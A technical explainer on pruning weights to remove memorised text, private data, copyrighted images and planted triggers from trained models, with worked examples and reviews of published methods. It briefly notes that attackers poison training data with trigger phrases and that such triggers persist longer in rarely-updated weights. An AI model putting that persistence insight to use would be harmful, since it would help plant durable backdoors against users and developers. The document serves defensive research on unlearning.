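# Pruning parameters to remove unwanted learned content from a trained model

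## What it means to remove something from a trained model

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the network makes predictions on examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. A language model trains on text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training sometimes leaves content in the weights that the developers don't want. A language model may recite a private person's phone number, an image generator may reproduce a copyrighted picture, and an attacker may have tampered with the training data so that a trigger phrase sets off bad behaviour. Pruning is one way to try to remove such content after training. A developer looks for a small set of weights on which the content depends and sets them to zero.

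### What a zero does

Networks arrange their weights in layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and passes the result on, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Each row of the matrix holds the weights that feed one neuron. Take a layer with three inputs and two neurons:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Wx = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

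The bottom neuron computes 1×1 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 9. Suppose this is the last layer of a toy language model, where 9 is the score for the token "555" (the start of somebody's phone number) and the harmless token "unlisted" scores 5. The model writes the token with the higher score, so it writes "555". If we set the 3 to zero, the bottom score falls to 3 and the model writes "unlisted" instead.

The same cut doesn't change the scores for an input whose middle number is zero. For example, the scores for (1, 0, 1) are 1 and 3 both before and after. The case for pruning relies on the same reasoning: if some weights matter only for inputs that elicit the unwanted content, a developer can zero them without changing the model's outputs for other inputs.

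Setting the whole bottom row to zero removes the neuron. Its output is then 0 for every input, and in a deeper network any later weights that multiply its output contribute nothing. This is more thorough but less precise, because it also removes whatever else the neuron did. The toy model could no longer raise the score of "555" in any context, including a harmless one.

Language models also contain attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer. Each head computes how much to draw on each earlier word, mixes the information from those words in those proportions, and adds the result to a list of numbers that the heads share. If three heads add (1, 0), (2, −1) and (0, 4), the total is (3, 3). If the last head's weights are set to zero, the total becomes (3, −1). To record which weights to keep, researchers use a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that they multiply with the weights entry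 by entry.

Pruning began as a way to shrink networks. LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, removed unimportant weights to trade off a network's size against its error on the training data. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, refined the choice of weights, partly to reduce storage and simplify networks. Content removal instead looks for the weights that matter most to the content being removed. It is a form of what *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls localized unlearning, which changes a selected subset of the parameters and leaves the rest alone.

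### Memorisation and the test for it

Removing a text from a model requires a way to tell whether the model contains it. The usual test comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A tester gives the model the first *k* tokens of a passage from the training data and lets it continue by greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. The passage counts as memorised if the continuation matches the original word for word. The paper's example is the training text "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model is given the first four words and continues with "555-6789", it has memorised the text and also revealed private information.

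A good model can continue many texts correctly without having stored them, so a correct continuation does not prove memorisation. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by planting errors in the training data. They trained small models on number sequences that follow a rule, but put a deliberate error in a few of the sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 14, 16, 18, 20, where the 11 should be a 12. Given the first five numbers, a model that applies the rule of adding two continues with 12. A model that continues with 11, 14, 16, 18, 20 must have memorised the sequence, because the rule would not produce the 11.

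Real text contains no planted errors, so researchers need a comparison. Carlini and colleagues asked for 50-token continuations, about 25 words, and gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a model of similar size that had trained on them completed 40%. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison a formal requirement. A claim of memorisation needs a matched set of texts from outside the training data, and the model must give the training text a higher probability than the matched texts can account for. Under this rule, short passages are weak evidence of memorisation. On Wikipedia articles, the language model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 10-token endings from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from within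 it.

The right target for removal is therefore seldom a completion rate of zero, because a model that has lost a text completely should still complete it about as often as it completes similar text from outside its training data. Extracting a text, when measured against a proper baseline, is evidence that the text is in the weights, but failing to extract it is only weak evidence of absence, because a different prompt might have worked. Cooper and colleagues explicitly make no claim about texts that fall below their test's threshold.

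Longer prompts can extract much more memorized text from the same model. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of the sequences in their sample from a model with 6 billion parameters when they gave it 50 tokens of context, and 65% when they gave it 450. They had chosen the sample to include many heavily repeated passages, and they estimated the rate for the training data as a whole at only at least 1%. The rate rose steeply with repetition in the training data. Deduplication, or deleting repeated copies before training, therefore helps, though some passages with only a few copies were still extractable.

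Removal experiments use two sets of examples. The forget set contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should still be able to do. Formal definitions define the retain set as all the remaining training data. For a large language model, that data is often too large to process or unavailable to the person doing the removal, who then has to use a sample or a separate test instead.

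The commonest measure of damage to a language model's general ability is perplexity, which tells how badly the model predicts ordinary text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 is perfect prediction. One of Sakarvadia and colleagues' small Wikipedia models had a perplexity of about 57 before any attempt to remove content, so a method that leaves it near 57 does little harm by this measure.

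### Three standards of removal

Papers use "unlearning" for almost any change to a trained model that is meant to remove an ability or the influence of some data. Their definitions of success differ so much that a result under one may be worth very little under another.

The weakest standard, the prompt standard, requires only that the model no longer produce the content when asked in the usual way. According to Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, evaluations of language models most often measure this. They count a text or fact as forgotten when the model stops giving the reference answers to a fixed set of questions, so a model that refuses every question would score perfectly.

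Under a stress standard, the content must also stay absent when the tester rewords the prompt, translates it, or trains the model a little further. Yoon and colleagues list published cases in which each of these brought back supposedly forgotten material, as did quantisation, the routine practice of storing weights at lower precision to save memory.

The strongest is a retraining standard, under which nobody can tell the treated model from one that never saw the forget set. Retraining means training a new model from scratch on everything else, and it meets this standard by construction, at the price of a whole new training run. Since training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), the comparison is between two spreads of possible models. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the established definition.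 For every set *R* of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{treated} \in R] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with "retrained" and "treated" exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the two spreads coincide. Small positive values allow a small difference. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) recasts the idea as a game from cryptography, in which an adversary tries to distinguish the treated model from a control model.

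Pruning can hardly satisfy the definition if it is taken literally as a comparison of weights, because a freshly trained network does not normally have a block of weights at exactly zero, and anyone inspecting the weights would see the difference. But Yoon and colleagues allow behaviour to be compared instead, and a pruned model might satisfy that version of the definition.

The retraining standard can also require less forgetting than one might expect. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a photograph of a cat that is labelled "chair" in the training data. A model will repeat that label only if it trained on that picture, so after removal it should label the picture "cat". Removing a correctly labelled cat picture should usually leave the model's answer unchanged, because the model can learn to recognise that cat from the other cats in the training data. Deleting examples is therefore a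 different task from deleting an ability. Removal of the ability to recognise cats should be judged against a model that trained on no cats at all, and a developer who has only a few sample pictures must find a change that also works on cat pictures well outside that sample. Researchers have not agreed on names for the two tasks. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting specified examples, while Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the broader task.

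The toy layer from earlier shows how a method can pass the prompt standard and fail the other two. With the 3 set to zero, the original prompt scored 5 for "unlisted" and 3 for "555", so the number stayed hidden. A reworded prompt might reach the layer as (1, 1, 3), and the pruned matrix would then score 3 for "unlisted" and 7 for "555", revealing the number. Further training can also reverse the pruning's effect. If it raises the last weight in the bottom row from 2 to 5, "555" scores 6 on the original prompt and is again the top token. Pruning removed one of the weights that supported the number, which was enough to change the top token on the original prompt, but it left the others in place. A real model has billions of weights, so there are far more ways for this to happen.

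Averages can hide the same failure. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) applied gradient ascent to 32 memorised passages, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting them. They stopped when the model predicted on average no more than 33% of the tokens correctly, its usual rate on unseen text. At that point, it still predicted more than 60% of the tokens correctly in five of the passages, and less than 10% in another eight. Scores far below the usual rate can also reveal what was deleted, because someone looking for traces can search for passages that the model predicts suspiciously badly. Gradient ascent is not pruning, but a pruned model can fail the retraining standard in either of these ways too.

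### Who asks for removal

Privacy law was the original motive for removing data from trained models. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. Researchers often read this right as covering models trained on the data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that this reading is still in dispute, and that destroying a whole model over one person's request would be extreme when the model also draws on the data of thousands of others. Retraining after every request would be very expensive, so cheaper methods are attractive. A request to erase data comes closest to the retraining standard because it concerns the influence of particular records, regardless of what the model outputs.

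Safety requests are usually about abilities. Developers may want a model that cannot help with biological or chemical weapons, or one without a planted trigger. The stress standard matters most for these requests, because there is often no complete list of training examples to delete and the people most likely to test the result are trying to break it. Bogen and colleagues add that even perfect deletion of training data does not guarantee anything about a model's outputs. For example, a model that never trained on a copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something very like him from what it has learned elsewhere.

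*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. If a model contains a copy of a book in the legal sense, every duplicate of the model is a new copy, and a court could in principle order the model destroyed, as the New York Times has requested in its suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. In November 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT did contain copies of song lyrics, a ruling now under appeal. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) objects that the relation between memorisation in the technical sense and copying in the legal sense remains unclear, even though the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research.

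Lemley and Cooper, a law professor and a computer scientist, expect American courts to find a copy in a model only where the work is easy to extract. Given a short opening snippet, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a near-exact copy of the whole first *Harry Potter* book, and they think a court would probably find a copy of the book in the model. The same procedure produced no such copy of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although Llama's training data included it. In intermediate cases, where a work can be extracted only after hundreds or thousands of attempts, they think a court would likely find no copy. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases but had no clients as of July 2026.) On their reading, a developer could escape liability for the model itself by making a book as hard to extract as *Sandman Slim*, without meeting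 the retraining standard. They still doubt that removal is simple, and warn that it can damage other parts of the model. The legal answer could also change after pruning, because it depends on the best extraction methods available at the time, and those keep improving.

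## How the parameters to remove are chosen

The best weights to prune are those whose removal raises the model's error a lot on the forget set and very little on the retain set. In principle, a developer could measure this directly by zeroing each weight in turn, recording the change in error on both sets, and restoring the weight before testing the next. But a large model would need billions of such trials, and LeCun and colleagues already thought direct measurement too laborious for the far smaller networks of 1989. Practical methods therefore estimate the effect of a removal from quantities that are faster to compute, such as how active a neuron is or how steeply the error changes with a weight.

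### The effect of removing one weight

If we vary a single weight and hold the others fixed, a slope and a curvature describe the error fairly well near the weight's current value. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes the error *L* by about

$$\Delta L \approx -g\,w + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h\,w^2$$

Here *g* is the slope, the rise in error per unit increase in the weight, and *h* is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The minus sign appears because setting the weight to zero changes it by −*w*. Training drives the slope towards zero on average over the training data, because if the slope isn't zero, adjusting the weight can reduce the error further. That leaves the curvature term, which LeCun and colleagues used to rank weights.

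The slope and the curvature depend on the data, so a developer can estimate them separately on the forget set and the retain set. The table gives the estimates for three weights, with *g* = 0 on both sets.

| Weight | *w* | *h*, forget set | *h*, retain set | Rise in forget error | Rise in retain error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
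| C | 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 200 |

Someone who looks only at the forget set will remove B, since that does the most damage there, but removing B damages everything else just as much. Dividing the forget rise by the retain rise ranks C first, but removing C achieves only a tenth of what removing A does. Subtracting the retain rise from the forget rise ranks A first, with 0.95, against about 0.1 for C and 0 for B. The ratio is still useful, because ten weights like C would match A's effect on the forget set with a tenth of the damage to the retain set if their effects simply added up.

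The size of a weight is a poor guide here. C is the smallest of the three but has by far the highest curvature on the forget set. Hassibi and Stork made the same objection to early pruning methods that deleted the smallest weights, since a network may need some of them to keep its error low.

The effect of removing two weights together often differs from the sum of their separate effects. The formula for removing both includes an extra term, the product of the two weights and a cross-curvature. Suppose two weights both equal 1, each has a curvature of 0.1, and the cross-curvature is also 0.1. Removing either one raises the error by 0.05, but removing both raises it by 0.2, because either weight, if kept, partly compensates for the loss of the other. Hassibi and Stork pointed out that LeCun and colleagues ignored the pair terms to keep the computation simple. A model with a billion weights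 has roughly half a billion billion pairs, too many to compute. Sakarvadia and colleagues built a removal rule on approximate curvatures, but its memory use grows with the square of the number of weights, and they left it out of their tests on models with billions of weights.

### Activation scores

It is much cheaper to run the model on some text and record which neurons respond. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used this to remove whole skills, mainly the ability to write computer code. Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block, in which one matrix feeds a wide row of neurons and a second matrix carries their outputs onward. A neuron's output for a given input is its activation. Pochinkov and Schoots observed that most feed-forward activations lie at or near zero, and inferred that a neuron conveys something when it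 departs from zero. A neuron that does so often on code and seldom on other text is a candidate for removal. Their usual score for a neuron *n* is

$$\text{score}(n)=\frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\varepsilon}, \qquad I(D,n)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|z_n(d)|$$

where $z_n(d)$ is the activation on input *d* and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Besides the mean absolute value of a neuron's activations, Pochinkov and Schoots tried three other measures of importance, which were the share of inputs with a positive activation, the root mean square and the standard deviation. For a neuron with activations 0, 0, 4 and 0, the mean absolute value is 1, the share is 0.25, the root mean square is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.7. The choice can matter because a neuron whose activation is always 3 has a standard deviation of zero and so looks unimportant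 by that measure, although setting it to zero would change the model's computation on every input. They found the mean absolute value the most reliable of the four.

The procedure removes neurons in rounds. Each round scores all the neurons, deletes the top-scoring 2%, and runs the text through the pruned model again to get new scores, because other neurons sometimes start performing the function of deleted ones. Deleting a neuron means setting its input weights, input bias, and output weights to zero. The experiments continued for 50 rounds, until no neurons were left, to trace the whole course of the damage. A developer would stop earlier, for example when accuracy on the retain set had fallen by a chosen maximum amount. The method can also remove single channels inside attention heads. It requires only a modest sample of text for each of the two sets and computes no gradients.

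A neuron may respond strongly to code but have no real effect on the rest of the model because its outgoing weights are too small. The ratio also has the problem seen with weight C. A neuron that averages 0.02 on code and 0.0001 on other text scores about 200, so it ranks above one that averages 2 and 0.1, which scores 20 but probably does far more for code. A larger ε partly corrects this. With ε = 0.01, the scores become about 2 and 18.

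In image generators, the target is usually a single memorised picture. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, guided by a text prompt. Different starting noises normally lead to different pictures, but a memorised prompt leads to nearly the same training picture every time. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) use this to detect memorised prompts in *Finding NeMo*. They run only the first denoising step from several starting noises, subtract each starting noise from the model's prediction, and compare the results in pairs on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. They count a prompt as memorised if its highest similarity is more than one standard deviation above the mean for ordinary prompts.

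Their method, NeMo, searches the part of the network through which the prompt's content reaches the image. For each neuron there, it records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activation over a set of ordinary prompts. For a memorised prompt *y* it then computes

$$z(y)=\frac{a(y)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where *a*(*y*) is the neuron's average absolute activation on the prompt. A neuron with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 that reaches 1.0 on the memorised prompt has a *z* of 6, which is highly unusual for it. The search then goes as follows:

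1. Switch off every neuron whose *z* is above 5 or below −5, and repeat the memorisation test.
2. If the prompt still counts as memorised, lower the limit from 5 to 4.75, then to 4.5 and so on, switching off more neurons until the prompt passes. At each reduction, also switch off one more of the most active neurons in each layer.
3. Take one layer at a time and switch its candidates back on. If the prompt still passes, they were false alarms and stay on.
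4. Do the same for each remaining neuron individually. The neurons whose return brings the memorisation back are the ones to prune.

Step 2 includes the extra neurons because some neurons vary widely on all prompts. If such a neuron has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, an activation of 5 has a *z* of only 2, so the search would otherwise miss the neuron.

NeMo needs the memorised prompt and some ordinary prompts for comparison, but not the training picture. Its weakness is that the search stops as soon as one particular prompt passes a test on the first denoising step. If a picture appears only when two neurons are both active, step 4 will switch one of them back on and prune the other, which is enough to pass. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that the selected neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network, which pruning leaves in place, then carry it out. The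 search also does not measure harm to the output for ordinary prompts, so NeMo prunes a neuron that behaves oddly on the memorised prompt even if that neuron does useful work elsewhere.

NeMo removes whole neurons. A finer method scores individual weights by combining the size of a weight with the size of its input. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced this score, called Wanda, to make language models smaller:

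$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input *j* to neuron *i*, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over a sample of data. Setting the weight to zero changes the neuron's sum by $W_{ij}$ times the input at each data point, so the score is the overall size of that change across the sample. Sun and colleagues delete the weights with the lowest scores because removing them will barely affect the model.

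Content removal instead prunes the weights with the highest scores. Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted*, use a set of memorised prompts to compute Wanda scores for the weights in the second matrix of each feed-forward block. For each neuron, they take the top 1% of incoming weights and select those that score higher on the memorised prompts than on an empty prompt. They repeat this over the first few denoising steps and zero every weight selected at any of them. The method needs as few as ten memorised prompts, and it uses the empty prompt in place of a retain set.

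A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 0.5, 2 and −1, and the sizes of their inputs are 6, 1 and 2.2 on the memorised prompts and 1, 1.2 and 2.1 on the empty prompt. The scores are then 3, 2 and 2.2 on the memorised prompts and 0.5, 2.4 and 2.1 on the empty one. If the rule considers the top two weights, it removes both 0.5 and −1. Removing the 0.5 makes sense, but the −1 is almost as important on the empty prompt as on the memorised ones. The rule removes it anyway because it sets no minimum difference between the scores. The comparison between the two scores also doesn't depend on the weight, since the same $|W_{ij}|$ multiplies both and cancels out. An empty prompt is also a poor substitute for a retain set, because a weight that responds to any text will tend to score higher on the memorised prompts, even if it has nothing to do with memorisation.

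NeMo searches different parts of the network from the version of Wanda used by Chavhan and colleagues, so the two can never select the same weights, yet either can stop a memorised prompt from reproducing its picture. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) cites such disagreement between pruning methods as evidence against the idea that a picture has one location in the weights. The disagreement at least shows that a successful removal does not prove that the rule found where the picture is stored.

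### Gradient scores

Activation scores leave out what happens later in the model. The slope *g* includes these later effects because it measures how changing a weight affects the final error. Backpropagation, the standard procedure in training, computes *g* for every weight in one backward pass.

The simplest rule of this kind is Durable, by Sakarvadia and colleagues. It runs the memorised sequences through the model, adds up the slopes for each weight, and zeroes the weights with the largest absolute totals in each layer. A variant ranks the weights of the whole model together, so that a layer with little to do with the content can keep all its weights. The idea came from research on planted triggers, which last longer if the attacker changes only weights that ordinary training seldom updates. Sakarvadia and colleagues guessed that memorised sequences are also stored in such weights. But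 Durable uses only the memorised sequences, so it may remove weights that ordinary text also depends on, such as those with steep slopes on both.

Another problem is that taking the absolute value hides whether removing a weight would help or hurt recitation. According to the formula, removing a weight changes the error by −*gw* to a first approximation. If *g* is 0.3 and *w* is 0.5, the change is −0.15, so the model gets better at reciting the sequence. Durable gives this weight the same score as one with *g* = −0.3 and the same *w*, whose removal would hurt recitation. Slopes can also cancel across sequences. If a weight has a slope of 0.4 on one memorised sequence and −0.4 on another, the total is zero, although the weight may matter to both.

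Slopes are also least informative about the texts that a model has memorised best. Suppose a memorised token has only one alternative and scores 10 higher, and this margin comes entirely from a weight of 2 multiplied by an input of 5. The model gives the token a probability of 0.99995. The error is almost flat there, so the formula, even with both its terms, predicts that removing the weight will raise the error by about 0.003. The error actually rises by 0.69, about 250 times as much, because the margin disappears and the probability drops to one half. The weights may still be ranked correctly for any one token, since the same factor shrinks all its slopes, but tokens to which the model gives lower probabilities will dominate the total.

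One remedy is to measure the slope at several points on the way to zero. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, did this to find what they call privacy neurons, in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They take a private text, such as a phone number in an email, and lower one neuron's activation in 20 steps from its normal value β towards zero. At each step they compute how strongly the probabilities of the private tokens $y_i$ respond to the activation $a_n$:

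$$\text{score}(n)=\frac{\beta}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\sum_i \frac{\partial \log p(y_i)}{\partial a_n}\bigg|_{a_n=\,j\beta/20}$$

The sum approximates how much the log-probability of the private text would fall if that neuron alone were zero. The formula with *g* and *h* estimates the same quantity from a single point. In the example with the margin of 10, the 20 steps give 0.57, reasonably close to the true 0.69. Wu and colleagues then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. If there are many private texts, they count how many texts each neuron is among the highest-scoring for, and remove the neurons with the highest counts.

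DEPN needs the private text and the words around it. It has no retain set, so a neuron that the model also needs for ordinary writing can score highly. Wu and colleagues tested DEPN on emails from the energy company Enron and removed random neurons as a control. They measured the leak of phone numbers by exposure, a score that falls by 1 each time the true number moves twice as far down the ranking of all possible numbers. Removing the selected neurons lowered the average exposure from 15.54 to 9.78, and removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 12.48. On this scale, random removal achieved about half of the improvement.

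The selection also depends on the wording. For numbers that followed "Contact me at" in the training data, exposure fell by 2.75 when the test prompt used the same words, but by only 0.45 when it was "My phone number is". Wu and colleagues count this as robustness because exposure fell for every prompt they tried. A more natural reading is that most of the chosen neurons were related to the original wording, and that much of the model's ability to recall the numbers depends on other parameters.

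Another drawback of voting is that a neuron with votes from hundreds of texts is likely to carry something the texts have in common, perhaps the format of a phone number, rather than any particular person's digits. The results with larger batches fit this explanation. With 1,000 private texts, removing 2,000 neurons (about 5% of those in the feed-forward blocks) lowered the exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity on other emails rose from 3.07 to 3.81.

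### Trained masks

Both scoring methods rate each weight or neuron separately and then remove many at once. These ratings are unreliable when weights can compensate for the loss of one another. Training a mask addresses this by testing whole sets of removals and improving the set step by step.

The technique comes from Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, who wanted to know whether a network with random weights already contains a smaller network that can recognise images. They never changed the weights. Instead, they gave each weight a score *s*, kept the weights with the highest scores in each layer, zeroed the rest, and trained the scores. With $Z_u$ for the output of neuron *u*, the input to neuron *v* becomes

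$$I_v=\sum_u w_{uv}\,Z_u\,m(s_{uv})$$

where *m* is 1 if the score is high enough for the weight to stay and 0 otherwise.

Ordinary training can't adjust these scores. A tiny change in a score nearly always leaves the mask as it was, so the slope of the error with respect to the score is zero. The straight-through gradient avoids the problem by pretending, in the backward pass only, that *m*(*s*) is equal to *s*:

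$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{uv}}\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,w_{uv}\,Z_u$$

The first and last factors on the right multiply to give the slope *g* for that weight, so the expression is *g* times *w*, which is the first term of the removal formula with the opposite sign. Training the mask therefore amounts to repeatedly estimating the effect of removing each weight from a network that already lacks the other weights currently chosen for removal. A zeroed weight still receives updates and can come back. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that when one weight replaces another at the same neuron and the rest of the mask stays fixed, the error on the current batch of data falls, as long as the error curve is smooth enough to ignore the curvature terms.

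Sakarvadia and colleagues adapted this to trained language models in a method called Subnet. High scores now mark the weights to drop, and the goal is to make the model as bad as possible at the memorised sequences. If *W* stands for the model's weights and *M* for a mask with exactly *K* zeros, the objective is

$$\max_{M}\; L_{\text{mem}}(M\odot W)$$

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. (The printed pseudocode for Subnet lacks the minus sign that turns an ordinary training step into a maximisation, but the description in words is clear.) Subnet needs only the memorised sequences, and for that reason it has the same blind spot as Durable. Of the three weights in the table, it would remove B.

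BalancedSubnet, their next version, adds the missing term. It also uses a set of random sequences, which serve as the retain set, and minimises

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(M\odot W)-(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{mem}}(M\odot W)$$

where λ sets how much the retain set counts. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Start from the original weights and, in every layer, zero the share of them that has the highest scores.
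2. Run a batch of mixed memorised and random sequences through the masked model.
3. Multiply the error on each memorised sequence by −(1−λ) and on each random sequence by λ.
4. Backpropagate the result and update the scores, leaving the weights alone.

With λ at 0.5, removing weight A improves the objective by half of 1.0 minus half of 0.05, or 0.475. Removing C improves it by about 0.05, and removing B doesn't improve it because the two halves cancel. If only one weight can be removed, the method should choose A, and it would still do so with λ at 0.9. The idea of weighing the two errors against each other came from Greedy, an older rule by Pratyush Maini and colleagues. Greedy deletes the weight with the steepest combined slope, then recomputes all the slopes before deleting another, so it becomes very slow on large models. BalancedSubnet gave the best balance of removal and retained ability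 among the methods Sakarvadia and colleagues compared.

The method can still remove the wrong weights. The developer fixes the number of removals in advance (Sakarvadia and colleagues tried shares from 0.001% to 30% of the model), and the method removes a share of every layer, even one that holds nothing relevant. The scores start out random, so after a short training run some weights may be selected only because their initial scores were high. Because the error on a memorised sequence has no upper limit, the objective keeps rewarding a higher error even after the model can no longer recite the sequence. A better target would be the error of a model that never saw it. The retain term protects only the abilities that the random sequences happen to exercise.

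A developer may have no retain data. In *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) create a substitute from the forget set. They use BERT to replace some randomly chosen words in each text, which might turn "Call Anna in Leeds" into "Call Peter in York". The new text has the same grammar and much the same vocabulary but lacks the private details. They then train a mask over feed-forward neurons to raise the error on the original texts, keep the model's predictions on the altered texts unchanged, and affect as few neurons as possible. Preserving those predictions is meant to spare what they call universal neurons, which handle grammar and other general matters.

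The mask values in this method can be any number from 0 to 1, and a lower value marks a neuron as more important to the forget set. Hou and colleagues select about 1% of the neurons and multiply each one's output by its mask value. Because these neurons also respond to unrelated text, the method scales their outputs rather than setting them all to zero, as pruning would. The altered texts are a better substitute for a retain set than an empty prompt, but they still resemble the texts to be forgotten. Training on them is therefore unlikely to reveal that a selected neuron also matters for something else, such as arithmetic or a different language.

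## Removing directions in a weight matrix instead of single weights

Zeroing single weights or neurons works badly if a memorised text depends on small contributions from thousands of weights that also do other work. The text may still depend on only a few directions. A direction is a fixed combination of weights that change together. Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}7&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

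Suppose ordinary text reaches this layer as (1, 1) and a memorised text reaches it as (1, −1). The outputs are then (10, 2) and (4, 0). To stop the response to the memorised text by zeroing single weights, a developer must zero both the 7 and the 3, since zeroing only one of them leaves a response of −3 or 7. But that also cuts the output for ordinary text from (10, 2) to (0, 2). A better edit lowers the 7 by 2 and raises the 3 by 2:

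$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The output for ordinary text is still (10, 2), and the output for the memorised text is (0, 0). The edit removed one direction, although none of the weights is now zero.

### The curvature edit

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, look for such directions in statistics from ordinary training text. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. Their method edits matrices in a language model's feed-forward blocks as follows:

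1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text. For each matrix, record the inputs *a* and the gradients *g*, which are the slopes of the error with respect to the matrix's outputs.
2. Average the products of all pairs of inputs to get a matrix *A*, and the products of all pairs of gradients to get a matrix *G*.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of both. Each eigenvector $v_j$ of *A* is a pattern of inputs, and its eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is the average squared strength of that pattern in the data. Each eigenvector $u_i$ of *G* is a pattern of outputs, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the average squared slope of the error along it.
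4. Rewrite the weight matrix in terms of these patterns. The coefficient $C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j$ is the strength with which the matrix turns input pattern *j* into output pattern *i*.
5. Rank the pairs of patterns by the product $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Keep the top pairs until their products add up to a share ρ of the total, set all the other coefficients to zero, and convert the result back into ordinary weights.

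The product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ is an estimate of curvature. For a single token, the slope of the error along the direction that links input pattern *j* to output pattern *i* is $(u_i\cdot g)(v_j\cdot a)$. The average of its square equals the average curvature if the target tokens come from the model's own predictions, which is how Merullo and colleagues compute the gradients. If the inputs and gradients also vary independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

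$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u_i\cdot g)^2(v_j\cdot a)^2\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\big[(u_i\cdot g)^2\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v_j\cdot a)^2\big]=\lambda_i\mu_j$$

James Martens and Roger Grosse developed this approximation, called K-FAC, to speed up training. It makes the pair terms that LeCun and colleagues ignored practical to compute, at least within one matrix. A matrix of 4,000 by 10,000 has 40 million weights, so a full table of their curvatures and cross-curvatures would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. *A* and *G* together have only 116 million.

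Suppose that in the small example the patterns on both sides are (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length 1, and that the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 for *G* and 4 and 1 for *A*. The coefficients and the products are then

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\4&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda_i\mu_j:\begin{pmatrix}12&3\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The products add up to 20. With ρ = 0.75, the kept products must add up to at least 15, so the method keeps two pairs (12 and 4) and zeroes the coefficients of the others. Converting back gives the matrix *W*′ above. With ρ = 0.6, the first pair is enough, because 12 is 60% of 20. Every entry of the edited matrix is then 3, and the output for ordinary text changes from (10, 2) to (6, 6). A lower ρ zeroes more coefficients, including some that are needed for ordinary text.

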